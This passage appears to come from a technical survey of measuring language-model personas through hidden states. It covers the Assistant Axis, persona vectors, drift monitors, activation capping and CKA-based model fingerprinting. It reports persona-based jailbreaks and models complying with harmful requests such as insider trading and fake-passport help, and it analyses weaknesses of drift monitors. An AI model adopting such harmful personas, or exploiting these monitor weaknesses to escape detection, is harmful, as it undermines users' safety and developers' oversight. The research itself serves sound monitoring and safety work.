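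To separate style from character, a researcher could ask the default assistant for a ghost story and a ghost persona for a debugging checklist. If the axis measures character, the assistant's ghost story should still score higher than the ghost's checklist.

Length has less influence here than in some other designs because averaging only over reply tokens leaves out the very large vector at the start of the prompt. But if role-play replies are systematically shorter, the axis will include whatever distinguishes early tokens from late ones.

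### Prediction across and within prompt types

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a similar technique for single traits in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A researcher writes pairs of prompts, one to elicit a trait such as evil and one to suppress it, and the model answers questions under each prompt. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researcher keeps only the replies that show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the mean hidden state for the replies that show the trait minus the mean for those that don't. The original version used five pairs of prompts and 20 questions.

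Chen and colleagues then tested whether projection predicts behaviour. They projected the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, and compared it with the trait score of the reply. Across system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.83. Most of this correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and it was weaker among prompts of the same type.

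An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose half the prompts discourage evil and half encourage it. The average trait scores are 10 and 90, with a standard deviation of 10 within each half. The average projections are 0 and 4, with a standard deviation of 1. If projection and trait score are completely unrelated within each half, the overall correlation is still

$$\frac{2\times 40}{\sqrt{(2^2+1^2)(40^2+10^2)}}\approx 0.87$$

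The projection in this example only detects which kind of prompt the model received. A developer already knows a deployed model's system prompt and wants to find the few conversations in which the model misbehaves under it, so the relevant correlation is the one within a single prompt type.

### Drift or a change of subject?

Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to study drift in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Three other models played the user, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The projection onto the axis stayed high when the user wanted help with code and fell when the user discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. This happened in all three target models, whichever model played the user. The simulated users were not typical, because they were told the purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior".

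Lu and colleagues then tested how well the user's latest message predicts the projection of the model's next reply. They converted about 15,000 messages into vectors with a small text encoder and used these in a regression. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, but only about 10% of the variance in its change since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position.

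That conclusion weakens the case for drift, if drift means that a model gradually leaves its character and stays out of it. A score with no memory could produce both figures. Suppose the projection depends only on the current message, apart from independent noise, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the projections that successive messages call for. The current message then explains this share of the change:

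$$R^2_{\text{change}}=\frac{R^2(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-R^2\rho)}$$

With $R^2=0.65$ and $\rho=0.55$, the result is 0.10. A correlation of 0.55 between successive messages is unsurprising because they usually concern the same subject. The projection would still fall during a conversation if the user's messages became steadily more personal or philosophical.

Lu and colleagues note that the conversation's history may still matter, because each user message depends on what came before it. One of their examples suggests that the score can recover quickly. After a prompt made Qwen play an information broker who deals in insider trading, its projection started low and fell when the user asked about the broker's background. It rose when the user asked for explanations, and eventually returned to the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next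 one, for help with a fake passport, in half of the reruns. The return to normal requests may have changed its behaviour as well as the score, although the harmful requests weren't the same.

Lu and colleagues averaged across conversations at every turn that at least ten of them reached. If conversations end at different times, the late averages come from fewer conversations, which may differ from those that ended earlier. The average can therefore fall even if the value doesn't fall in any single conversation.

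### Pretraining or the text?

When base Gemma read the post-trained version's role-play replies, its principal components closely matched the post-trained model's, as did its role vectors. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts. These components come from centred vectors, so the shared direction cannot explain their match, though it might explain the cosines above 0.99 between individual role vectors.

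The match fits Lu and colleagues' view that models inherit these axes from pretraining, but any model that reads the same text competently might produce similar components. The comparison can't show that the base model would enter the same states when generating its own text.

A better test uses replies that the base model wrote. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. They described a character called Alex, had the unfinished model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", and built persona vectors from its continuations. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these vectors to the hidden states of the post-trained model still made its replies more evil, sycophantic or impolite.

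This is good evidence that post-training reuses directions from pretraining, although it concerns a few traits and not the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from steering base models. When they added the Assistant Axis to the hidden states of base Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B, the models completed "My job is to" more often with supportive work, such as therapy or consulting, and less often with religious purposes. A direction that encoded only an explanatory style probably wouldn't make supportive work more common in the completions.

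### What steering and capping show

Steering changed how readily the post-trained models adopted roles. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen. After they pushed its hidden states away from the assistant end, it replied that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering toward the assistant end reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. These jailbreaks assigned the model a harmful persona and succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering.

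They also developed a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold $\tau$. With $v$ scaled to norm 1, it replaces each hidden state $h$ by

$$h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

Capping leaves a hidden state above the threshold unchanged and moves one below it up to the threshold. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests. (Anthropic's summary of the same work gives a reduction of roughly 50%.) Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. Capability tests can also miss damage. *Steering at the Source* found that scores on a general knowledge test barely changed under ordinary steering, even after the model's text became incoherent.

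These interventions show that later computation in the model uses the component along the axis, and that changing it changes behaviour. A passive readout needs something more, namely that ordinary variation in the projection comes mainly from persona. Suppose the projection $s$ is the sum of a part $p$ that reflects character and an unrelated part $c$ that reflects topic and style. Then

$$\text{corr}(s,p)=\sqrt{\frac{\text{var}(p)}{\text{var}(p)+\text{var}(c)}}$$

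If topic and style contribute three times as much variance to the projection as character does, the projection's correlation with character is only 0.5. Steering along the same direction could still change the model's character reliably. The layers also differ, since Lu and colleagues read the projection at the middle layer (layer 32 in Qwen), but capping worked best at layers 46 to 53.

In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model one of the 275 roles and a harmless question, recorded the projection of its answer, and then made a harmful request. They used 2,750 first turns and 440 harmful requests. Lower projections went with a higher rate of harmful answers. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance. Replies near the assistant end very rarely preceded harmful ones.

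However, the role prompt could cause both results, because it was still in the context when the model received the harmful request. A low projection also doesn't identify which character the model is playing. The model was about equally far from the assistant when prompted as an angel or a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

Pushing a model's hidden states in any direction might disrupt its behaviour, so a steering result needs a comparison. In work published in May 2026, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared steering with the persona vector to steering with a random direction. For a second comparison, they took the replies used to compute the persona vector, swapped each reply's label (trait or opposite) with probability one half, and recomputed the difference of means. They tested four traits at five points in pretraining, with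 three random seeds for each comparison and the same steering strength throughout.

Neither the random nor the shuffled directions raised trait scores by much, and the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. For sycophancy, both comparisons mostly lowered the score, while the real vector raised it by up to 42.5 points. This rules out the possibility that any vector of the same size would have the same effect.

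Shuffling the labels cannot show that the direction represents persona alone. If evil replies are shorter than harmless ones, shuffling removes the length difference along with the difference in character, so a vector that captured only length would differ from the shuffled one just as clearly. A stricter control keeps the suspected confound and removes the persona, for example by subtracting the mean hidden state of short default replies from that of long ones.

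Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that the format of the text has a large effect on the direction. They built three vectors for evil, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosine between any two was below 0.5, so less than a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along another. Changing the judge model had far less effect. Vectors built with different judges from text in the same format had cosines of 0.93 or more.

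All three vectors nevertheless made the model more evil, in every format tested:

| Vector built from | Rise in evil score: descriptions | Dialogues | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

The vector built from dialogues was the weakest of the three even on dialogues. Successful steering with a vector therefore doesn't show that it is the one correct direction for a trait, and three monitors built from these vectors could rank the same replies quite differently.

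When the assistant axis is used only to monitor a model, the random and shuffled directions need to be tested as monitors too, rather than by steering. A researcher would project the same conversations onto many of these directions, divide each score by its standard deviation over ordinary replies, and check whether the assistant score falls further than the others. Axes for other roles, such as librarian minus all other roles, are a stricter comparison. If the librarian score falls just as far in conversations about grief, the change isn't specific to the assistant.

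### Drift measured by behaviour

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, measured drift without hidden states, so they could include closed models. They collected 57 long sessions in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on software. At various points they copied the conversation so far and, in the copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it likes best. They then discarded the copy, leaving the original session unaffected.

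A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The tested model also answered the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length and structure. The drift score is the difference between the two answers' scores. This design holds the user's latest message constant, which Lu and colleagues' conversations did not.

In one long session, 17 of 23 models had an absolute drift score of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 stayed near zero. After real work, a model was more likely to name a favourite language than to say it has no preferences. Answers to factual questions such as 7 times 8 hardly differed, so the session had not simply made the answers worse.

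Across all 57 sessions, drift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score was already 0.68 after a single agent step. Parts of an unrelated session, or the real session in shuffled order, had about the same effect as the real history. The text currently in the context seems to matter more than how the conversation developed, as the memoryless account of the projection predicts.

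Both the size and the direction of the measured drift depend on the judge. Over the 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average drift of 0.165, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The ranking of models varied less between judges. Drift also varies widely among newer models, from 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.01 for GPT-6.

A short reminder restored assistant-like answers in nearly all the models. But the reminder included the statement "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which is close to the answer that gets the top score. The result shows that the models still follow instructions, but it is weaker evidence that the reminder restored the assistant persona.

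Ding and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison between the projection and behaviour. They used Lu and colleagues' published axis to steer Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant after part of a coding session. As they increased the steering strength, the projection recovered smoothly, but the judge's score ended 0.24 lower. The correlation between the two was −0.80. If it is based on the four steering strengths, it is weak evidence for an inverse relationship, because 4 of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation at least that negative.

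The failure to recover is still a problem for anyone who uses the projection to confirm that a model is back in character. The failure may not occur with stronger interventions, because Ding and colleagues steered only layer 32, and Lu and colleagues had found that capping needed several layers at once to be useful. The questions also differ, since stating a favourite language is a much smaller departure from character than encouraging a user's delusions.

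### Counting minds by persona

Some philosophers use the same measurements to ask which entity, if any, would be the mind when someone talks to a language model. Beckmann and Butlin defend three candidates. The first is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses. The second is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active, so a change of persona would replace one mind with another. The third is the machinery in the model that produces a persona, so the same mind would be present whenever that persona appeared, in any conversation.

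Beckmann and Butlin's case for counting minds by persona starts from coherence. If beliefs and desires should be attributed to whatever unit lets them best predict behaviour, a persona is a good candidate, because a single conversation can contain incompatible values. Coherent preferences also matter for welfare, since it is hard to benefit or harm something that has none. Beckmann and Butlin then argue from persona vectors and the Assistant Axis that personas occupy a few stable regions of the model's hidden states, with boundaries between them, without which any division into minds would be arbitrary.

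A person can survive a drastic change of personality, and a new persona can still draw on everything the model stored earlier in the conversation, so personas may be more like personalities than like separate minds. The evidence for a low-dimensional persona space is also limited to a single study of 275 roles.

The measurement problem affects the argument about boundaries most. One example used in that argument is a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which Qwen comes to speak as a conscious being while its projection falls. If the user's latest message largely determines the projection, the fall may reflect the subject of the conversation, and a request for code could raise the projection again. If the projection marked the boundary between minds, changing the subject could then end one mind and begin another, which would be strange.

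Beckmann and Butlin's own small experiment fits this concern. They replayed the conversation and capped the projection only while Qwen was writing. Its replies stayed near the assistant end of the axis, but capping barely changed the projection over the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turns. The simpler description is that the projection follows whoever's words the model is reading.

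Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence for a persistent persona. After the same kind of conversation, they edited the vectors that attention had stored for Qwen's earlier replies, moving them along the axis without changing any words. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten runs, and the edited model called itself a language model in all ten. Stored activations therefore affect how the model describes itself, even when the transcript stays the same. It is still an open question whether these activations form separate regions with natural boundaries.

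### Controls for a drift monitor

A drift monitor should separate the effect of the conversation's history from the effect of the current request. If $m$ is a fixed neutral question, the quantity of interest is

$$\text{drift}_t=\text{proj}_v(\text{reply to } m \text{ in a new conversation})-\text{proj}_v(\text{reply to } m \text{ after turn } t)$$

The monitor can ask $m$ in a copy of the conversation, as Ding and colleagues do, so that the user never sees it. The replies will still differ in wording. Having the model read one fixed answer after each history, as in Nadaf's experiment, removes that difference, along with any effect of persona on the choice of words. Other causes of a low score need their own controls:

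| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Subject or genre | Compare with default replies to similar requests in new conversations |
| Reply length | Average the same number of tokens from each reply |
| Larger or smaller hidden states | Report the cosine with the axis next to the projection |
| A general change in the hidden states | Project onto shuffled-label axes and axes for other roles |
| The texts used to build the axis | Rebuild it from different roles and formats, and compare the scores |
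| Conversations that end early | Follow the same conversations from the first turn to the last |

The alarm threshold should be set using ordinary conversations on the same subjects, including emotional ones in which the model behaved well. A threshold based on coding sessions would flag many conversations with upset users, whether or not the model had done anything wrong.

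## Comparing two models: CKA, chance levels and fingerprints

A drift monitor compares replies within one model, where each dimension of the hidden state always has the same role. The dimensions of two different models usually don't correspond in this way. Developers may still need to compare models, for example to check whether an updated model resembles the one that passed a safety evaluation, or whether someone has copied their weights.

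### When cosine works between models

The order of a model's dimensions is arbitrary. A developer can reorder them, along with the weights that use them, and the model still produces exactly the same text. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to recognise copied models, did this to Llama 2 7B and found a cosine similarity of zero between the original and reordered weights.

Separately trained models differ in more than the order of their dimensions. If their directions are unrelated, the cosine between their hidden states will be close to 0 even when both states represent the same thing. In 4,096 dimensions, it typically deviates from 0 by about 0.016. If the models have different widths (numbers of dimensions), the cosine is undefined.

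Unlike most pairs of models, a model and its fine-tuned version mostly use the same dimensions for the same roles, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights. G. and Lindsey found this when the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B read the same web pages. For seven of the eight properties by which they grouped hidden states, the cosine between the two models' centred averages at layer 21 was 0.33 to 0.74. But when the post-trained model read its own chat replies instead, all eight cosines were negative.

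*Personality Vector* (2025) used cosine in this way to compare two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one prompted to have a trait and the other fine-tuned to have it. The cosine between their hidden states on a personality questionnaire was above 0.90 across the layers, which the paper takes as strong agreement between prompted and fine-tuned personality. But two versions of one model share a strong common direction and most of their processing, so a high cosine is likely whatever their personalities. A useful baseline would be the cosine between a model prompted to have one trait and a model fine-tuned to have a different one.

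Even when both models read identical text, the score depends on the number of inputs, the models' widths and how many layers the researcher searches for a match.

### What CKA compares

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does not need the two models to share coordinates, because it compares relationships between inputs. For each model, a researcher computes a table of dot products between the hidden states of every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables.

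Let $X$ contain one model's pooled hidden states, with a row for each of $n$ inputs, and let $Y$ contain the other model's hidden states for the same inputs in the same order. After subtracting the mean row from each,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},\qquad K=XX^\top,\quad L=YY^\top$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the linear version of CKA, which most studies use, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

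*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed CKA for neural networks. The score stays the same if you rotate either model's space, reorder its dimensions or multiply all its hidden states by one number. Adding the same vector to every hidden state also leaves the score unchanged, because CKA centres them. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

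Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between sets of hidden states that have at least as many dimensions as inputs. Such a measure would be useless with 200 texts and 4,096 dimensions. The drawback of their choice is that directions with large variance dominate CKA, much as they can dominate cosine.

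CKA can also be high when the two models share very little structure. For the post-trained Llama reading its own replies, G. and Lindsey report a CKA of at least 0.79 for six of the eight properties at layer 21, despite the negative cosines, though their main text gives 0.2 to 0.5 for this comparison. They conclude that the averages had rotated into new directions but kept their arrangement. However, each set of averages was sorted by a single quantity. If the averages lie along a straight line in each model, with the same relative spacing, CKA is exactly 1 whatever the lines represent.

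### The score of two unrelated models

Suppose the two models' hidden states are independent random vectors with $d$ dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction. Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $n$ random products, so its expected square is $n$. There are $d^2$ entries, so the numerator of CKA is about $nd^2$.

The matrix $X^\top X$ also has about $d^2$ entries with an expected square of $n$, but each of its $d$ diagonal entries is about $n$. Its squared norm is therefore about $nd^2+n^2d$, or $nd(n+d)$. The same holds for $Y$, so

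$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated models would score about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs and 0.998 on 10 inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.976 for 200 simulated inputs in 8,192 dimensions, as the formula predicts.

The score is high because unrelated vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. Each table then has large values on its diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike. A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts for the omission. It reduced the score to 0.001 in Tang and colleagues' simulation.

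Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along principal component $i$. The same derivation then gives

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{D}{n+D},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

$D$, the effective dimension, equals $d$ when all directions have equal variance and 1 when a single direction has all of it. If one dimension has a share $p$ of the variance, $D$ can be at most $1/p^2$. Parupudi reports that the largest dimension of Qwen2.5-7B has 15% of the variance, so $D$ is at most about 44, although the model has 3,584 dimensions.

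| Inputs | Chance CKA, $D=50$ | $D=1{,}024$ | $D=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

A high effective dimension also raises the scores of models that really are similar. If the CKA would be $c$ with unlimited inputs, the expected score with $n$ inputs is about

$$\frac{n\,c+D}{n+D}$$

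This is a weighted average of $c$ and 1, with weights $n$ and $D$ respectively. For a true value of 0.25 and 1,000 inputs, it gives 0.63 when $D$ is 1,024 and 0.85 when $D$ is 4,096. Wider models can therefore look more alike than narrower ones with the same true similarity.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of $D$ for real models. Tang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models on 200 questions. Debiasing lowered the average score of unrelated pairs from 0.718 to 0.646 and that of related pairs from 0.843 to 0.801. Solving for $D$ gives 51 from the unrelated pairs and 54 from the related ones, so the chance level in this study was probably about 0.2. The models' full widths would suggest a much higher level, about 0.95.

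Processing can change the effective dimension $D$. Standardising each dimension shrinks the dominant ones, which usually raises $D$ and the chance level. Adding random noise has the same effect. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that noise increased ordinary CKA between pooled hidden states, so it reports debiased CKA. Debiased CKA can be too low when researchers record only some of a network's dimensions, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025). This matters more for brain recordings than for language models, where every dimension is available.

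### Does CKA solve the length problem?

Mitra and Kumar propose CKA to correct for the effect of length on cosine similarity. In CodeLlama 7B, switching from cosine to CKA reduced the variance in Python's apparent closeness explained by length and two other surface features from 72% to 13%. The standardised coefficient for the length ratio went from +0.86 to −0.37. They conclude that there is no evidence that Python is especially close once the length artefact is removed.

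Their use of CKA is unusual because they compare two texts within one model. The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are tokens that occur in both texts, and for translated sentences they required only three such tokens. In Mistral 7B, the average CKA was 0.9997 for both English–French and English–German pairs, and CKA was almost unrelated to length.

A score that hardly varies cannot depend much on length or on anything else. With so few tokens, chance alone produces a very high score. Centring three rows leaves only two independent ones, so the chance level is $50/52$, or 0.96, for an effective dimension of 50, and 0.9995 for the full 4,096 dimensions.

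The score may also be high for other reasons. The formula printed in the paper has no centring step. Without centring, a strong shared direction makes all the entries of each table nearly equal, and two such tables have a cosine near 1. If the matched tokens include the start of the text, its very large vector would dominate the same entries in both tables.

Mitra and Kumar's results suggest a problem with centring. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA on centred data is identical to an older statistic, the RV coefficient. But Mitra and Kumar report length coefficients of −0.37 for CKA and +0.51 for RV on the same programs, so they cannot have computed both from the same centred data.

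Giant vectors might also explain why the average CKA between Python and the other languages was 0.65 in CodeLlama 7B but 0.997 in CodeLlama 13B. Both models are built on Llama 2. Llama 2 13B has giant vectors only at the first token, so in CodeLlama 13B they would fall in the same row for every program. Llama 2 7B also has them at a full stop or line break, so matching could pair a giant vector in one program with an ordinary one in another. Printing the token norms would test this guess.

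The change of sign is also hard to interpret. Programs of similar length probably share more tokens, and the chance level falls as the number of tokens rises, which alone could contribute to a negative coefficient. A direct check would compare each English sentence with the translation of a different sentence, using the same number of shared tokens. If those pairs also score 0.9997, the result is not evidence about translation.

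CKA has a more basic drawback for personas because centring removes any constant difference between them, which is the difference the researcher wants to measure. Suppose a pirate persona and the default assistant answer the same 240 questions, and the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the pooled hidden states of their replies. If every pirate vector equals the matching assistant vector plus one constant vector, that constant is the persona direction. Centring removes it, so CKA is exactly 1, because CKA compares only how each persona's vectors vary across questions.

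### Calibrating with shuffled inputs

Researchers can estimate the chance level from the data without knowing the effective dimension. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its hidden state for one text is paired with the other model's hidden state for another. Their method works for any similarity score with a known maximum:

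1. Choose the inputs, pooling rule, score and layers in advance. Also choose how to summarise the layers, for example by the best-matching pair.
2. Compute the observed summary $s$.
3. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, using the same shuffle at every layer, and recompute the whole summary. Repeat this $K$ times, with $K$ at least 200.
4. Sort the observed and shuffled values together and take the one at the 95% point as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
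5. Report the calibrated score and the p-value:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),\qquad p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled values}\ge s\}}{K+1}$$

For example, an observed CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81 becomes 0.21. The rescaling makes sense because, by the earlier formula, it would turn the inflated score back into the true value $c$ if $\tau$ were exactly $D/(n+D)$.

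Recomputing the whole summary in step 3 matters because many studies compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and about 51 would exceed a 5% threshold by chance. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers and found that the highest CKA rose with the number of layers. Shuffling the inputs and repeating the entire search corrected this, but calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest score did not.

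The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable if the models are unrelated. When inputs come in groups, such as several questions about one story, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups. Shuffling only among texts of similar length gives a baseline that includes the similarity due to length.

Gröger and colleagues used their method to retest the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that models become more alike internally as they grow, even when one processes images and another text. The retest covered 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity score correlated with the language model's capability:

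| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Distance after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure takes each input's ten nearest neighbours in one model and finds what fraction are also among its ten nearest in the other. Its chance level is $10/1{,}023$, or about 0.01, at any width. More capable language models still shared more neighbours with vision models, but the evidence that their overall arrangement of inputs was also more similar largely disappeared. The distances between neighbours didn't match either.

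Even without the trend, the models had something in common, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure.

### Unrelated models are not at chance

A shuffling test checks whether two models respond to the inputs in related ways at all. Any two competent language models that read the same questions will pass, so the test is too weak to support a claim about shared identity or origin.

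Tang and colleagues measured the similarity between seven unrelated pretrained language models, meaning that none was derived from another. They compared the models' last-token hidden states on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Even after debiasing, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. The highest score was between two sizes of Qwen2.5, which count as unrelated here although they have the same developer.

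When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a higher average CKA between untrained models (0.86) than between trained ones (0.61). The two results conflict on whether training raises or lowers CKA, but untrained networks score well above zero in both studies. This is plausible because even a random network produces similar hidden states for texts that share many tokens. A researcher who attributes similarity to what two models have learned should therefore also report the score for untrained versions.

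*Convergence Without Understanding* also shows that a high CKA can occur without good performance. The four base models it tested had an average CKA of 0.96 on the problems that all four got wrong, compared with 0.83 on those that all four got right. The number of inputs cannot explain this difference, because the models all got fewer problems right (100) than wrong (173), and having fewer inputs raises the chance level.

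### Fingerprints for derived models

REEF, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, uses CKA as a fingerprint to detect whether one model derives from another. It gives both models the same 200 TruthfulQA questions and compares their hidden states, usually at layer 18. At that layer, models derived from Llama 2 7B had an average CKA of 0.997 with the original, while unrelated models averaged 0.22.

The fingerprint survived heavy modification. A mathematics model trained on a further 700 billion tokens still scored 0.996, and versions of Llama 2 cut down to 1.3 billion parameters scored at least 0.93. The scores of unrelated models fell as Zhang and colleagues added questions, as the chance formula predicts. The score of 0.22 is close to the chance level of 0.20 for an effective dimension of 50, so these models may have had little in common beyond chance.

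Later studies found a smaller gap:

| Study | Related models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, layer 18 | 0.997 on average | 0.22 on average |
| *FNF* | 0.74 to 0.998 | 0.37 and 0.42 |
| Tang and colleagues, ordinary CKA | 0.84 on average | 0.72 on average |
| Tang and colleagues, debiased CKA | 0.80 on average | 0.65 on average |

*FNF* (2026) proposes a rival method but calls REEF the best fingerprint based on internal representations. The unrelated models it tests have the same architecture as Llama 2 but different training data. Tang and colleagues used newer models and followed REEF's original settings. Newer models may be more alike, perhaps because they learn from similar data, although differences in implementation could also contribute.

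Scores also depend on the choice of questions. *SELF* (2025) compared Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models on five datasets, and the highest score was 0.68, on film reviews. Zhang and colleagues had counted scores of 0.62 and 0.67 as successful identifications of two of the models that went into a merged one. A fixed threshold that accepts those two models would therefore also accept an unrelated model in *SELF*.

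REEF still works fairly well for ranking candidates. In a test with 34 models in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the true parent first for 15 of 22 suspect models and among the top three for 21, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97. But Tang and colleagues found that, after debiasing, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

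*Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) reports that REEF gave almost the same scores to fine-tuned copies, models of one family and unrelated models. The paper attributes this to the safetensors file format, which is an unlikely cause because a file format should not change the weights or the hidden states they produce.

Some newer fingerprints apply CKA to more distinctive features. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses it on differences in attention between paired prompts, and reports scores of 0.99 for related models and 0.16 for unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues instead measure how much each layer changes the hidden state, how that change varies across layers, and how far the hidden state has moved from its starting point. They report better separation than REEF. For either method, the baseline should be unrelated models of similar age and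 size, tested on the same inputs.

### Shared ancestry and shared persona

A fingerprint match is evidence that two models have a common origin, but their characters may still differ. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with models derived from it, including Vicuna, a chat assistant (CKA 0.9985), and Code Llama, a programming model (CKA 0.9947). A fingerprint is meant to be unaffected by fine-tuning, which is often the source of a persona. Conversely, two helpful assistants from different developers may behave alike and still have a low CKA.

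CKA can stay nearly the same through training even when the hidden states change. *PRISM* (2026) compared three models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards good answers. It used 200 prompts per type of text and averaged the hidden states for each prompt. Each model's CKA with its base version was nearly the same before and after this stage, and the paper concludes that reinforcement learning adds no further shift in the representations. But CKA would not have changed if reinforcement learning had moved every hidden state by the same amount along a persona direction, and small changes in low-variance directions would barely affect it.

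A model and its fine-tuned version share coordinates, so subtracting their hidden states on the same text is more informative. The calculation is the same as in Nadaf's experiment, except that the weights differ and the prompt stays the same.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how much such a difference can reveal about the fine-tuning. It subtracted the base model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's at the first few tokens of random text unrelated to the fine-tuning. It then looked up which words the difference made more likely and gave them to an AI agent that had to infer what the fine-tuning was for. Adding the difference to the model's hidden states made the model write text resembling the fine-tuning data.

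This difference still mixes persona with everything else that training changed, such as subject knowledge. To isolate persona, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on a cautious adviser's answers and another on a reckless adviser's, keeping the questions and facts the same. Subtracting one copy's hidden states from the other's would cancel much of what both learned. Comparing the cautious copy with a third, tuned on the same answers in a different random order, would show how much two runs differ by chance.

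Comparing personas in unrelated models requires a common basis. If the models have equal width, a researcher can run neutral texts through both and find the rotation that best maps one model's hidden states onto the other's. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million free parameters, so fitting it requires many texts, and the researcher has to check the fit on new ones. The researcher then applies the rotation to the first model's pirate direction. If the models represent the persona similarly, the rotated direction should be closer to the second model's pirate direction than to its directions for a sailor or a tax adviser.

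## Testing a persona measurement against behaviour and intervention

A persona score can still predict the model's behaviour poorly after length matching, centring and comparison with a shuffled baseline. These corrections remove particular errors from the score, but they don't test whether different scores go with different behaviour or whether the model uses the measured vector when it writes. A study of demographic groups shows that hidden states can match facts about the world quite closely and have almost no effect on the output.

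### Demographic groups inside Mistral-7B

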